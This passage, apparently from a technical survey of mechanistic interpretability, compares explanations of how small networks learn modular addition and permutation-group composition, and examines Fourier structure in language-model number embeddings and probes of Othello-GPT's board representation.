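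The same frequency analysis also applies to the networks that Zhong and colleagues excluded because their embeddings were not circular. McCracken and colleagues identified the frequency of each principal component of the embeddings. Plotting two components against each other gave a circle if they had the same frequency and a looping curve if they didn't. A looping curve can therefore come from plotting one coordinate of one circle against one coordinate of another, so it is no evidence of a third algorithm.

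### Discs and tori

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues studied all the units of one frequency together. Each input pair (a, b) gives a point with one coordinate per unit, and the question is what shape the p² points form. If every unit's two phases are equal, its preactivation is

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = (cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ.

Whatever the value of φ, the unit mixes the same two quantities, the coordinates of the sum of the two embeddings. The points therefore fill a flat disc, twice as wide as the one the Pizza's midpoints fill. If the phases vary independently, the units mix four quantities: cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb. The points then lie on a *torus*, the surface of a ring doughnut, with one circle for a and another for b.

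By the theorem, a group of simple neurons produces either a disc or a torus, never the single circle of the Clock. But the simple-neuron model already excludes the Clock because it allows no products, so the argument depends mainly on how well that model fits. Strictly, nearly equal phases also produce a torus, which looks like a disc only because it is very thin in its extra dimensions.

The most direct evidence comes from Zhong and colleagues' own networks, Models A and B. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded them and examined one frequency in each. In both models, two principal components accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variance in the preactivations, the points filled a disc, and the units' outputs after the ReLU were strongest when a and b lay close together on the circle. Zhong and colleagues had treated dependence on that distance as the distinguishing feature of the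 Pizza algorithm.

To find out how typical this is, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained networks of four designs. Two were transformers, one with constant attention and one with ordinary attention. The other two had no attention. They were MLP-Add, which adds the two embeddings, and MLP-Concat, which joins them end to end. The main text appears to give 703 networks in all, but the appendices specify 703 of each design, or 2,812 in total.

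For each unit, they recorded the input pair that activated it most. If the unit's phases are equal, this pair has a = b. They also computed the centre of mass of each unit's activations. They then compared the designs using *maximum mean discrepancy*, a distance between two distributions that is zero when they are identical.

| Designs compared | Strongest activation | Centre of mass |
|---|---|---|
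| Constant and ordinary attention | 0.034 | 0.021 |
| MLP-Add and constant attention | 0.097 | 0.058 |
| MLP-Add and ordinary attention | 0.124 | 0.069 |
| MLP-Concat and constant attention | 0.199 | 0.213 |
| MLP-Concat and ordinary attention | 0.172 | 0.195 |
| MLP-Add and MLP-Concat | 0.289 | 0.261 |

A figure caption in the same paper gives slightly smaller distances between the two transformers, 0.024 and 0.018. On either set of figures, the transformers are much closer to each other than to MLP-Add. This is hard to reconcile with the original account, in which constant attention only adds the embeddings and ordinary attention multiplies them. Under that account, the constant-attention transformer should resemble MLP-Add more than it resembles the other transformer. However, every difference in the table is statistically significant.

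For deeper networks, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used *Betti numbers*, which count a shape's connected pieces, loops and enclosed cavities. A disc has the numbers (1, 0, 0), a circle (1, 1, 0) and a torus (1, 2, 1). They trained 100 seeds of each design with one, two and three hidden layers. The first layer was usually a disc in MLP-Add and both transformers, and a torus in MLP-Concat. From the second layer on, MLP-Add and the transformers had discs or circles, while MLP-Concat had circles. The logits generally formed a circle. The software classified some as discs, but it had missed a small hole in the middle in every case the researchers checked by hand.

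Betti numbers cannot settle the dispute over the logits, because they are the same for a broad ring as for a thin circle. In the Clock formula, the logits for one frequency have the same strength for every input pair, so they form a thin circle. In Yip and colleagues' network, the strength varied with the distance between the inputs, so the logits formed a broad ring. Distance irrelevance was designed to detect this breadth.

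### The outlier

MLP-Concat is the one design that clearly differs from the rest. It has separate weights for its two inputs, so a unit's two phases, φ₁ and φ₂, need not agree. Suppose there are many simple neurons whose phases are spread evenly. If φ₁ = φ₂ in every unit, their contributions to the logits add up to a multiple of the Pizza formula, as Yip and colleagues had worked out. If φ₁ and φ₂ are independent, changing a or b only shifts phases that the sum already covers evenly, and the total is a multiple of the Clock formula, cos(w(a + b − c)), even though the network has no attention and no multiplication before the ReLU. This also suggests why Zhong and colleagues found such high distance irrelevance in networks that concatenated the embeddings, a result they had left unexplained.

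Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues do not regard MLP-Concat as an exception to universality. The disc is a projection of the torus, obtained by adding a's coordinates to b's, and they argue that all four designs break down the same map, from a torus to a circle, in different ways. But once the inputs lie on two circles, that map is modular addition. Any network that gets the sums right must approximate it, so the fact that the designs share it is not evidence that they share a method. The intermediate shapes are better evidence of the method, and the disc, like the Pizza, cannot distinguish between pairs of opposite inputs, whereas the torus can.

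### The original measurements, repeated

Models A and B are similar in their preactivations, but Zhong and colleagues computed their two measurements from logits and gradients. In an appendix, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues repeated both measurements on their own networks, using every combination of a, b and c instead of a random hundred. The results for the two kinds of transformer overlapped, so neither measurement could always distinguish them.

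The two kinds of transformer still differed. The maximum mean discrepancy between them was 0.775 for gradient symmetricity, which Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues label "very strong", and 0.208 for distance irrelevance, which they label "moderate". As a rough scale, the distance between the transformers is 12 per cent of the distance between MLP-Add and MLP-Concat for the units' strongest activations, 17 per cent for distance irrelevance and 58 per cent for gradient symmetricity. The last figure is hard to reconcile with the appendix's conclusion that the two transformers are very close under all metrics. The researchers trained the two kinds with different learning rates and weight decay, which may account for some of the difference.

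Their explanation is that both measurements mainly detect whether units have unequal phases, and that ordinary attention makes unequal phases easier to learn. They add that ordinary attention acts as a weak nonlinearity and a few first-layer units carry a second-order term alongside the simple one. So although they say the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice", a small amount of its multiplication does occur where Zhong and colleagues said it would.

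One of the original experiments is also hard to reconcile with the unified account. When Zhong and colleagues cut the embeddings down to a single circle, Model B's accuracy, unlike Model A's, did not depend on the difference between a and b. If both models work from the same disc, something after it in Model B must compensate at the differences where the disc gives little information about the sum. Unequal phases, products from the attention layer and a correction like the one in Yip and colleagues' network are all candidates. The Clock formula doesn't fit perfectly either, since Model B's correct logits varied with a + b, and under the formula they would not.

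One way to decide would be to delete the second-order terms from Model B's first layer and repeat these measurements. McCracken and colleagues did something similar when they replaced units with fitted waves, but they scored the result by accuracy, which can stay perfect even when a network's logits and gradients change considerably.

### What the template leaves open

The aCRT fits so many networks partly because its requirements are weak. In the example with p = 67, the unit is active on 33 of the 67 numbers, and all 33 count as one approximate coset. The definition sets no limit on a coset's length, so the positive half of any wave qualifies. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that every sinusoidal function satisfies their theorem about approximate cosets, and that the substantive task is showing that units are sinusoidal. The template does exclude a memorized table of answers, and it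 predicts how the number of frequencies grows. It doesn't specify whether a unit's phases match, where products arise or which sums a damaged network would get wrong. Models A and B seem to differ on these points, so the template can be true of both without explaining how either computes.

Accounts from 2026 fill in some of this detail, though in different ways. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* analyses networks that add their two inputs, with p = 23 and 512 hidden units. It replaces the ReLU with squaring to simplify the analysis. Each unit then contributes cos²(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b − c)) plus noise that depends on its phase. If the phases are spread evenly, the noise cancels across units. If all eleven frequencies are also equally represented, the output has a peak at the right answer and two peaks half as high at 2a and 2b. For 3 + 5, the highest-scoring wrong answers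 are therefore 6 and 10. The aCRT does not predict which wrong answers score highest.

Another result in the same study favours unification. The researchers trained a network with ReLU, then replaced the ReLU with other functions without retraining. The network still got every sum right with absolute values, squares or fourth powers, but its accuracy fell to about 4 per cent, which is chance level, with x or x³. Zhong and colleagues had distinguished the two algorithms by their nonlinear step, which is multiplication for the Clock and the absolute value for the Pizza. Squaring a sum multiplies its terms together, and this network worked equally well with squares and absolute values, so the nonlinear step is a poor way to tell the two algorithms apart.

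*Beyond Neural Collapse*, by contrast, describes networks that compress to a single circle when p = 97, although with one circle the correct answer scores only slightly higher than its neighbours. McCracken and colleagues say that single-frequency solutions are possible but rare, and that they found them only at the edge of the range of training settings they tried.

The shape of the waves is also in question. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, trained networks with 256 ReLU units and p = 97, and found that the input weights follow square waves, which jump between two values instead of varying smoothly. The best-fitting sinusoid explains only 81 per cent of the variance of a square wave. The output phase was still the sum of the two input phases, as in a simple neuron. Swaroop then replaced all the weights with ideal waves. Accuracy on unseen sums was 99.92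 per cent with square input waves and 99.96 per cent with cosines, against 99.98 per cent for the original network, so we cannot tell from accuracy which description is right.

Swaroop also trained networks on data in which 30 per cent of the answers were wrong. The networks got 0.40 per cent of unseen sums right, which is below chance. When Swaroop kept the frequencies and phases of their weights and replaced everything else with ideal waves, accuracy rose to 95.8 per cent. Swaroop concludes that the networks had already encoded much of the correct algorithm while memorizing. But the original networks could not add, so finding the template in a network's weights does not show that the network computes its answers that way.

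## Composing permutations: two explanations of similar networks

Modular addition is one of a large family of tasks that involve composing two elements of a *group*. A group is a set with a rule for composing any two elements to give an element of the same set. The rule must be associative, one element (the identity) must change nothing, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. The numbers from 0 to p − 1 form a group under addition modulo p. The rearrangements of n objects also form a group, Sₙ, where composing two rearrangements means doing one after the other. Two teams trained networks of the same design on S₅, which has 120 elements, and came to different conclusions about what the networks had learned.

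The networks have a separate embedding for each of the two elements, a and b, followed by one layer of ReLU units and a logit for each of the 120 possible answers.

### Cosets and representations in S₃

S₃, the group of permutations of three objects, is small enough to work through by hand. For three cards in positions 1, 2 and 3, one permutation leaves every card in place, three swap two cards, and two *cycles* move all three. The product ab means "do b first, then a". If b swaps the cards in positions 1 and 2 and a swaps those in positions 2 and 3, then ab moves the card in position 1 to position 3, whereas ba moves it to position 2. The order therefore matters, unlike in addition.

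A *subgroup* is a set of permutations whose compositions all stay within the set. A *coset* is the set we get by composing every member of a subgroup with one fixed permutation. The identity and the two cycles, called the *even* permutations, form a subgroup. Composing them with a swap gives the three swaps, called the *odd* permutations, so this subgroup has two cosets. The two permutations that leave card 1 in place form another subgroup, which has three cosets. If we apply the fixed permutation second, each coset contains the permutations that send card 1 to a particular position. If we apply it first, each coset contains the permutations that move the card from a particular position into position 1.

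A *representation* assigns a matrix to each permutation, so that composing permutations corresponds to multiplying matrices. Each permutation of the corners of an equilateral triangle is a rotation or reflection, which a 2 × 2 matrix describes. The sign representation assigns 1 to even permutations and −1 to odd ones, and the trivial representation assigns 1 to all of them. These three are the only *irreducible* representations of S₃, meaning that they don't split into smaller ones. The 3 × 3 matrices that shuffle three coordinates split into the trivial representation, along the vector (1, 1, 1), and the triangle representation, on the plane perpendicular to it.

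| Permutation | Sign | Trace of triangle matrix | Cards left in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Swap | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cycle | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The *trace* is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

### Multiplying matrices

Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the networks turn a and b into matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiply them to get ρ(ab), and give each answer c the logit

trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹),

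where c⁻¹ is the inverse of c. When c = ab, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest trace. With the triangle representation, the right answer scores 2 and the wrong ones score 0 or −1. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2 cos(w(a + b − c)). The Clock is thus a special case, and each frequency is a separate representation.

The network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely used two of the seven irreducible representations of S₅: the sign and the four-dimensional "standard" representation, the counterpart of the triangle. Traces from these two explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the logits. Of the 128 hidden units, 119 carried only the standard representation, 7 carried only the sign, and 2 never became active. The entries of ρ(ab) accounted for 11.3 per cent of the variance in the standard units, but the network depended on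 them. Deleting them raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing, while deleting the parts due to ρ(a) and ρ(b) separately did not raise it.

Across 50 seeds, the sign and standard representations appeared most often. The other four-dimensional representation and the two five-dimensional ones were less common, and the six-dimensional one never appeared. The same analysis fitted networks trained on seven groups, though transformers consistently learned fewer representations than networks without attention. Dimension was only a loose predictor of which representations the networks learned, less reliable than Chughtai and colleagues had expected. They could not explain why one four-dimensional representation was much more common than the other.

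### Comparing positions

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment with 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆. Before the ReLU, each unit adds a number that depends on a to a number that depends on b. Stander and colleagues noticed that these numbers took only a few distinct values, one for each coset of some subgroup. To measure this for a function f and a subgroup H, they added up the variance of f within each coset and divided by its overall variance:

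C_H(f) = Σ Var(f within a coset of H) / Var(f)

The result is 0 if f is constant on every coset, and roughly the number of cosets if f is unrelated to H. More than 99.2 per cent of units scored below 1 for some subgroup, and most of those scored below one millionth. Removing all the units that scored 1 or more left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks.

A unit of this kind can check where the product sends a card without multiplying any matrices. Give the three positions the values v₁ = 1, v₂ = 0 and v₃ = −1. To check whether ab moves the card in position i to position j, the unit computes

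max(0, v[the position from which a moves a card to j] − v[the position to which b moves the card from i]).

If b moves the card to the position that a takes it from, the two values cancel and the unit outputs zero. Otherwise the difference is positive or negative, and a second unit with the signs reversed can detect the negative cases. The last layer gives such units lower weights for answers that move i to j than for other answers, so an active unit counts against those answers. Checking every i and j identifies the permutation. Stander and colleagues illustrate the mechanism in S₅ with the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for the five cosets.

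### The same unit in two bases

Suppose a function on S₃ has the value p on even permutations and q on odd ones. It can be written as

(p + q)/2 + (p − q)/2 × sign,

which is a combination of the trivial and sign representations. "Constant on the even and odd permutations" and "a combination of trivial and sign" therefore pick out exactly the same functions. One description uses the two cosets as its basis, and the other uses the two representations.

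The position-checking unit is a similar case. A function that depends only on where b sends card 1 has three free values. We can describe it by those values, or by their average and two coordinates in the triangle representation. The unit's values, 1, 0 and −1, average to zero, so its trivial part vanishes and it lies entirely in the triangle representation. It would be correct to call it either a triangle unit, as Chughtai and colleagues would, or a coset unit, as Stander and colleagues would.

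Neither property implies the other. The trace of the triangle matrix lies in one representation, but it equals 2 only at the identity, so it isn't constant on the cosets of any subgroup with more than one member. Conversely, the cosets of many subgroups of S₅ involve several representations. Stander and colleagues say they cannot explain why each trained unit nevertheless converges to only one.

### What remains in dispute

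The disagreement is now about how the units work together. Stander and colleagues found no evidence of matrix multiplication except for the sign representation, whose matrices are single numbers. They argue that the logits resemble traces because the network counts the cosets that ab and c share. The table for S₃ shows how this can happen. The trace is always one less than the number of cards left in place, so counting the cards that ab and c send to the same position gives the trace plus one.

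Recovering ρ(ab) from the hidden units doesn't show which explanation is correct either. The logits are weighted sums of those units, so if the logits follow the traces, ρ(ab) must be linearly readable from the hidden layer, whatever algorithm the network uses.

The choice of description also affects how much networks appear to differ between seeds. Stander and colleagues found units that were constant on the cosets of the same ten-element subgroup but used one of two representations, depending on the run. These are different circuits under the matrix account but the same circuit under the coset account.

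Stander and colleagues also tested their account by intervening on the networks. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated these tests on addition modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, that group's only subgroups are the identity alone and the whole group, so the coset account cannot apply. Both teams averaged accuracy over 128 networks.

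| Intervention | S₅ | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the two embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs to the units | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of one input | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Every intervention had the same kind of effect in both groups, so passing these tests is weak evidence for the coset account, although failing them could have refuted it. However, the comparison rules out only exact cosets, and the approximate cosets that McCracken and colleagues describe do exist modulo 53.

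### Accuracy bounds as a test of explanations

Wu and colleagues proposed a stricter test. If an explanation captures how a network works, it should help to prove that the network is accurate with less computation than trying every input. They wrote programs called verifiers that take a network's weights and an explanation and return a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The bound holds even if the explanation is false, but a false explanation will usually produce a weak bound.

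A verifier first builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly, and calculates the margin between the correct answer's logit and the highest wrong one for each input pair. It then bounds how much the real network's logits can differ from the idealized ones. The real network must be correct on every input pair whose margin exceeds this bound.

Wu and colleagues' own explanation adds detail to the position-checking units. In S₃, the values v₁, v₂ and v₃ are the heights of the triangle's corners, measured from its centre along some direction. The representation permutes the corners. Wu and colleagues call any set of vectors that a representation ρ permutes in this way a *ρ-set*. They found that all the units in a circuit share one direction, each pair of corners has a unit, and the corners also determine the output weights. In S₃, the unit that checks i and j has weight −1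 for answers that move i to j and ½ for the rest. With v = (1, 0, −1), the nine units together give the right answer a logit of 2 and the five wrong ones logits of ½, ½, −1, −1 and −1.

These six logits are the same, up to reordering, for every input pair, so the verifier needs to run the idealized network only once. No unit multiplies matrices, but traces still explain 80 per cent of the variance in these logits, so the matrix account could look right even though it is wrong.

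The same structure explains the odd test result that replacing ReLU with the absolute value makes the network more confident in answers that are already right. ReLU(t) equals t/2 + |t|/2, and the t/2 terms cancel when we add up all the units, so the replacement only doubles the logits.

Wu and colleagues applied the verifiers to 100 networks trained on S₅, all perfectly or almost perfectly accurate. Trying all 14,400 input pairs took an average of 2.20 seconds per network. The ρ-set verifier took 0.75 seconds, excluding the time needed to find the explanation. Its bound averaged 50.4 per cent, but was near 100 per cent for roughly half the networks and 0 for most of the others. The coset verifier returned 0 for every network.

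The zeros for the coset account come from a verifier that Wu and colleagues wrote themselves, and they had to assume the worst wherever the account left a weight unspecified. They accept that some of these assumptions may have been too pessimistic and that a poor bound is not strong evidence against an explanation. The zeros do show that constancy on cosets does not constrain a network enough to guarantee that it is accurate.

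The unified account keeps both earlier observations about single units. Wu and colleagues prove that a function lies in one irreducible representation and is constant on cosets if and only if it comes from a ρ-set. They argue that neither observation is a complete algorithm, because the matrix account treats the ReLU step as a black box and the coset account leaves many weights undetermined.

The ρ-set account applies to fewer networks than the observations it combines. All 100 networks had units that fitted both earlier descriptions, but only 55 fitted the full account. In some of the other 45, the units did not share a direction, and these networks tended to have higher loss and larger weights. Others lacked units for some pairs of corners. The account failed for 48 per cent of networks on S₄ and 78 per cent on A₅, the group of even permutations of five objects.

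### Why training finds representations

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that training leads to part of this structure for any finite group. With probability one over the random starting weights, each hidden unit converges to a single nontrivial irreducible representation ρ, together with its complex conjugate if that is different. The unit's dependence on a then takes the form u · ρ(a)w, for fixed vectors u and w, and its other weights take matching forms. The proof shows that training increases an energy function, and that every other resting point is either unstable or reachable only from a set of starting weights with probability zero.

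The theorem assumes a two-layer network that squares its preactivations instead of applying ReLU. The network trains on every input pair, by continuous gradient descent, with its weight vectors held at unit length. The outputs must be small enough for a simplified loss to approximate the real one. For commutative groups, under a further technical condition, He and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide network gets every answer right. For other groups they assume this and check it by experiment. Because training holds out no pairs, the theorem does not explain grokking.

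The theorem also supports the representation half of the unified account better than the coset half. The function u · ρ(a)w is constant on cosets if u or w is a corner of the triangle, or the equivalent vector in a larger group. But the theorem also allows other vectors, so it does not explain why Stander and colleagues found cosets in almost every unit.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that researchers still discover which representations a network uses only after training it. Wu and colleagues can partly explain why networks learn some representations more often than others. A complete circuit needs a unit for every pair of vectors in a ρ-set. The standard representation of S₅ therefore needs at least 25 units, while the other four-dimensional one needs at least 100. The six-dimensional representation, which never appeared in Chughtai and colleagues' 50 runs, would need 400. The fewer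 units a representation needs, the more often the networks learned it.

He and colleagues instead found that more units settled on the higher-dimensional representations in wide networks trained on S₄. They attribute this to the random starting weights, which on average give each representation a share proportional to its dimension. The networks behind the two results differ in width, activation function and training procedure, and it is not known which of these accounts for the different results.

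## How inputs and labels are encoded

The networks that add numbers or compose permutations receive each input as an arbitrary symbol. Researchers could have encoded the same inputs differently or looked for other variables inside the network. Some of these changes only express the same computation in another form, while others lead training to a different solution. Changing the labels can also make a variable that seemed tangled easy to read.

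### A shift that the network absorbs

The simplest change adds a constant to every input. A first-layer unit computes w·x + b. If we replace x with x + m and b with b − w·m, the unit computes

w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b,

and nothing after it changes. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, used this fact to test methods that score each pixel of an image by its importance for the output. They trained a network to recognize handwritten digits, with pixels running from 0 (black) to 1 (white). By adjusting the first layer's biases, they then built a twin that takes pixels from −1 to 0. Both networks classify 98.3 per cent of images correctly, and their outputs agree on every image.

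Methods based on the gradient alone gave the same map for both twins. Multiplying the gradient by the input gave different maps, because the input had changed. The XOR network with OR and AND units shows the same effect. On the input (1, 1) both units are active and the gradient of y is −1 for each bit, so multiplying gradient by input gives each bit a score of −1. If we write the bits as −1 and 0 instead of 0 and 1 and adjust the biases to match, the same input becomes (0, 0) and both bits score 0.

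*Integrated gradients* averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline image to the actual one, then multiplies by the difference between the two. With an all-zero baseline, the maps for the twin networks again differed, because zero means black in one encoding and white in the other. Using the darkest pixel value as the baseline made the maps agree under a uniform shift, but not when Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard to every image. A method that estimates its reference point from the covariance of the data produced matching maps under both shifts.

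The twin networks share their weights only because the researchers built one from the other. Training a new network on the shifted pixels would be a different experiment, because gradient descent changes a first-layer weight in proportion to the pixel it multiplies. A black pixel therefore causes no change to its weight if black is encoded as 0, but does if black is −1. Even if the networks trained on the original and shifted pixels started out equivalent, they would diverge after one step, and their gradient maps could then differ too.

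### One-hot inputs and learned embeddings

Networks with a single hidden layer trained on addition modulo p learn about p/2 frequencies when the inputs are *one-hot* encoded, meaning each number has its own input line. With p = 59, that is all 29 available frequencies. McCracken and colleagues found that adding either a trainable embedding between the input and the hidden layer or more layers reduces this to a handful.

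The number of frequencies a network uses changes what an explanation has to cover. Suppose the logit for c is the sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over all 29 frequencies w, with equal strengths. The right answer then scores 29 and every wrong answer scores exactly −½. With five frequencies, the wrong answers' scores vary, and which ones come closest to the right answer's score depends on the frequencies the network happened to learn.

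The embedding doesn't enable the network to compute anything new. Multiplying the embedding matrix by the next layer's weights gives a single matrix of first-layer weights. With 128-dimensional embeddings and p = 59, that product can equal any first layer the one-hot network could have had. The difference must therefore come from training, and McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why it arises. Weight decay is one possible cause, because shrinking two factors favours a product of low rank, which has room for fewer frequencies since each takes up two dimensions. This argument doesn't carry over directly to an extra hidden layer, where a ReLU separates the two matrices.

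### Number embeddings in language models

Language models receive text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and learn an embedding for each. Llama 3's tokenizer gives every whole number from 0 to 999 its own token. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, applied a Fourier transform to the embeddings of such numbers in many models to measure how strongly the embeddings repeat every T numbers.

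Every tested model trained on natural text had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. These models included transformers such as GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, models without attention such as Mamba, and word embeddings that predate transformers. Counts of how often each number occurs in the training text have the same peaks, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

A peak at period 10 suggests that a model has sorted the numbers by their last digit. To check, Fu and colleagues trained linear probes to read the remainder of n modulo T from its embedding. They scored the probes on held-out numbers, which is essential here, since a linear classifier can fit almost any labelling of 1,000 points in 1,024 dimensions. They report Cohen's kappa,

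κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T),

which is 0 at chance and 100 per cent for a perfect probe. The table gives κ at period 10 for models of roughly 300 million parameters, all trained on the same 10 billion tokens with one of two optimizers, AdamW or Muon.

| Model | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 72.1% | 85.4% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 69.7% | 77.8% |
| Mamba-2 | 80.1% | 76.7% |
| LSTM | about 0 | – |

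A κ of 85.4 per cent means the probe gets about 87 per cent of last digits right. Two older kinds of word embedding, trained on the same text, reached only 27 and 29 per cent.

The LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, had more Fourier power at period 10 than the Transformer, yet its probes performed at chance. Using four layers instead of twelve made no difference. Adding *residual connections*, which let each layer add to its input instead of replacing it, raised κ to 39 per cent at period 10 and 85 per cent at period 2. Recurrence alone therefore doesn't explain the LSTM's result, and Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are also recurrent. The LSTM also lacked normalization layers and had little more than half as many parameters outside its embeddings, so the comparison doesn't isolate one cause for the rest of the gap.

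### What a Fourier peak implies

Fu and colleagues explain the mismatch with a theorem. Group the N numbers by their remainder modulo T. Let μᵣ be the average embedding of group r, μ the average of all the embeddings, and Φ the total Fourier power at period T and its harmonics. Then

Φ = N × (the average over r of |μᵣ − μ|²).

If Φ is zero, all the group averages coincide. Logistic regression, the kind of probe used in these experiments, then does no better than chance, so it needs Fourier power to beat chance. Other linear classifiers can sometimes do better than chance even when Φ is zero. Suppose three even numbers have the embeddings −1, −1 and 2, and three odd numbers all have 0. Both averages are 0, but a threshold at −½ still classifies five of the six correctly.

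To prove that power is not sufficient, the researchers construct one-dimensional embeddings:

e(n) = A × (n mod T) + B × (n divided by T, rounded down).

Φ depends only on A. Suppose T = 10 and A = 1. If B = 0.001, the number 347 maps to 7.034 and every number ending in 7 maps to a value between 7 and 7.099, so nine cuts separate the ten last digits. If B = 10, every number maps to itself. Φ is unchanged, but a ten-class linear classifier can divide a line into at most ten intervals, so its accuracy on the last digit is at most 10.9 per cent.

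This example shows power at period 10 but not a peak, because on the plain number line period 10 doesn't stand out from the neighbouring frequencies. An example with random noise does have a peak. Suppose each embedding is a tenth of the number's last digit plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. With 1,000 numbers, the peak at period 10 is about 26 times as high as the noise around it, because the Fourier transform combines data from all of them. A probe must classify each number separately, and even the best possible one gets only about 14 per cent right.

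The LSTM's representations of numbers with the same last digit vary widely along some directions, which obscures the periodic signal. Along the direction that best separates the last-digit groups, the ratio of between-group to within-group variance was about a hundredth of that in the Transformer.

Fu and colleagues list the grokking study by Nanda, Chan and colleagues among those that inferred modular structure from Fourier spectra. The criticism is weaker for this study because its authors also removed individual frequencies and measured how much performance fell.

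### What the training text contributes

To find out where the readable structure comes from, Fu and colleagues retrained the Transformer while limiting what it could learn from the text. In some runs they restricted how much text it could process at once, and in others they replaced the numbers.

| Condition | κ at period 10 |
|---|---|
| Unaltered text | 85.4% |
| At most eight numbers visible together | 77.2% |
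| Context of 64 tokens | 72.0% |
| Only one number visible at a time | 45.0% |
| Context of two tokens | 40.6% |
| Runs of numbers copied from other documents | 28.8% |
| Each number redrawn at random, by overall frequency | chance |

The peaks survived in every condition, including the last, where the network could learn only how common each number is. The readable structure depended on which words and other numbers a number appeared with. In a follow-up test, the model trained on unaltered text learned six- and nine-digit addition faster than the model trained on random numbers. The geometry of the embeddings may not explain this difference, because the second model also lacked everything else about numbers that could be learned from the text.

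Larger models have more of this structure. In eight published models, from 124 million to 671 billion parameters, κ was above 98 per cent at periods 2, 5 and 10. Remainders modulo 7 were at or near chance in seven of the eight, but κ reached 84 per cent in DeepSeek-V3, the largest. Remainders modulo 3 were at chance in both GPT-2 models but almost perfectly readable in three of the larger ones. Someone studying GPT-2 alone could therefore have concluded that language models encode only remainders tied to base ten, which would not have held for the other models.

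### Tokenization and addition

The tokenizer was decisive for models trained only on sums, which have no text to learn from. Fu and colleagues trained 300-million-parameter Transformers from scratch on addition, with two seeds for each optimizer. In one task, the numbers had up to nine digits, which the tokenizer splits into chunks of three. In the other, the numbers and their sums were below 1,000, so each was a single token.

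When numbers were split into three-digit chunks, every run developed sharp peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, and probes at those periods were almost perfect. Chunking turns ordinary addition into modular addition. To add 1,700 and 2,600, the network has to produce 300 as the last chunk, which is 700 + 600 modulo 1,000. Each of the other chunks is also a sum modulo 1,000, plus any carry.

With single tokens, the spectra varied with the optimizer and the seed, and the probes stayed near chance. Only one of the two AdamW runs learned to add unseen pairs. Nothing in this task favours the number ten, because no sum exceeds 999, so the correct sums are the same modulo 1,000 as modulo 1,111.

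These networks may still have periodic structure even though the probes scored at chance. The Muon runs had Fourier peaks at other periods, and networks that add modulo a prime use circles whose frequencies don't divide the modulus. A probe for remainders modulo 2, 5 or 10 would miss such circles.

Another experiment trained networks on six-digit addition and changed only the tokenizer. A network whose tokenizer split numbers into three-digit chunks learned the usual structure, while one with a token for almost every number did not. However, the second tokenizer has up to a million symbols instead of a thousand, so each appears far less often in training.

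The base in which numbers are written also matters. Training on sums in base 15 produced readable remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15, but in base 16 the peaks fell at arbitrary frequencies and the probes failed. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, since 10 and 15 are products of smaller coprime factors and 16 is not. The evidence for this explanation is thin, because 16 is the only base tested that lacks such factors.

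### Black and white, mine and yours

The choice of labels can also determine whether a representation looks linear. The best-known case is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Kenneth Li's team trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board, and each move flips any opposing discs it traps in a line. The network's only input is the list of moves. Li's team found that linear probes could not reliably classify a square as black, white or empty, but small neural networks used as probes could. They concluded that the network represents the board non-linearly.

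*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) kept the same network but changed each disc's label from black or white to "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) or "yours" (belonging to the opponent).

| Probe and labels | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 5 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 62.2% | 74.8% | 75.0% | 74.8% |
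| Non-linear, black/white/empty | 63.4% | 88.6% | 97.5% | 98.7% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 90.9% | 94.8% | 99.0% | 99.6% |

In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained their own Othello networks and obtained almost the same linear-probe accuracies, about 75 per cent with the old labels and up to 99.5 per cent with the new ones.

The two sets of labels differ by an XOR. A disc is black if it belongs to the player to move and that player is black, or if it belongs to the opponent and white is to move. If o is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and t is 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is, then the disc is black exactly when o × t = 1.

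Suppose the network has one direction for o and another for t. A linear probe on these directions computes a score c + uo + vt, which should be positive for black and negative for white. The scores for the two black cases, (o, t) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1), add up to 2c, and so do the scores for the two white cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). 2c would therefore have to be both positive and negative, so no such probe exists. A non-linear probe can separate black from white, since two hidden units are enough to compute XOR.

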